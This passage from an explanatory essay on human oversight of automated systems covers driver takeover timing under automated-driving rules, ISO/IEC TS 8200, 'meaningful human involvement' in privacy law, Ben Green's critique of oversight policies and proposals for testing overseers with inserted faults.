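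For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop first if nobody responds. At 130 km/h a car covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 160 metres to stop. The demand must therefore come more than half a kilometre ahead, unless the car slows down earlier.

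The road ahead may not be clear for the full 10 seconds. If a fallen load is much closer than that when the sensors detect it, the car has to brake or swerve by itself. The car may also begin to stop immediately after a severe failure.

The lognormal estimate in the previous section implies that 10 seconds is enough for about 99% of the drivers who notice the demand. It is less certain that they understand the traffic by then, since the drivers Pipkorn and colleagues studied took about 15 seconds to look at the road as much as usual. The regulation partly addresses this. When the driver takes hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that she is attentive before it hands over control, though she can always override it by steering or braking with her hands on the wheel. The car must also switch off any film on its built-in screen when it issues the demand.

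A driver may fall asleep before the car issues a transition demand, so the car must check that she has shown at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If not, it warns her, and if she hasn't reacted after 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. In the slowest case the rules allow, a driver who falls asleep could travel for 55 seconds or more before the car begins to stop.

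The car must stop automatically if nobody responds, so the regulation doesn't need a success rate for drivers. Safety depends on the automatic stop, which engineers can test many times without finding new volunteers.

#### ISO/IEC TS 8200 and human involvement

ISO/IEC TS 8200 applies to automated AI systems of any kind, so it couldn't sensibly set one time limit for all of them. Developers have to supply the figures for their own systems. The specification covers how an outside party can observe and change a system's state, how control passes from one party to another, what resources the transfer takes, and how to deal with uncertainty during the transfer. It also describes ways to verify controllability. Compliance is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

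Privacy law addresses control over individual decisions, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", but gives little detail on what makes involvement meaningful. California is more specific, requiring a human reviewer to know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, to analyse that output and any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision.

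These conditions are useful, and they exclude a reviewer who approves every recommendation unread, but a reviewer who reads each file carefully and misses every error would still satisfy them. The regulations' duties on automated decisions do not apply to technology that a person uses in this way, so a company can avoid the duties by adding a reviewer who meets the conditions, without showing that the reviewer improves any decision.

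### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those used to assess defendants or decide on benefits. He argues that such policies can do more harm than good. The evidence he reviews suggests that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for, because they follow wrong recommendations, override right ones, and don't reliably improve when given an explanation.

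If so, an oversight rule leaves the algorithm's errors in place. Worse, it makes the algorithm easier to adopt, since officials can answer criticism by pointing to the person with the final say. That person may also get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had looked away from the road, but Uber had left the car with no other safeguard.

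Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would review this case before the agency could go ahead.

People do sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) describes an American child welfare agency that used a tool to score the risk in calls reporting possible abuse or neglect. A technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override some recommendations. This was similar to a trial with deliberately inserted faults, although the fault was accidental. The staff had experience of the work and other information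 about each family, advantages that many overseers lack.

Others accept much of Green's evidence but want to repair oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Johann Laux proposes that institutions treat overseers as fallible, for example by requiring them to justify decisions, having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. Gaube and colleagues agree that the mere presence of an overseer can create an illusion of control, and call for clear roles, several layers of oversight and regular evaluation. These proposals seem compatible with Green's, since he also wants institutions to take more responsibility for oversight. They differ mainly in what happens while there is no evidence that oversight works. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas a rule like Article 14 lets the provider assert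 that its oversight works.

Even weak oversight is better than none if the agency would use the algorithm anyway. But Green argues that the agency might not have been able to use it without promising that a human would be in charge. Testers can't answer Green with the comparison groups described above, because everyone in them works with the same system. They would need another group that does the job without the algorithm. If people overseeing the system make worse decisions than that group, the oversight has not made the system acceptable, however many errors they catch.

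Regulators could ask for such trials, but would have to decide which faults to insert and what share of them people must catch. Gaube and colleagues warn that legal criteria for oversight are hard to turn into measurements and that standard tests may not capture how an organisation really works. A provider could also train its staff to catch the known faults. Regulators could make that harder by keeping the faults secret and changing them each year.
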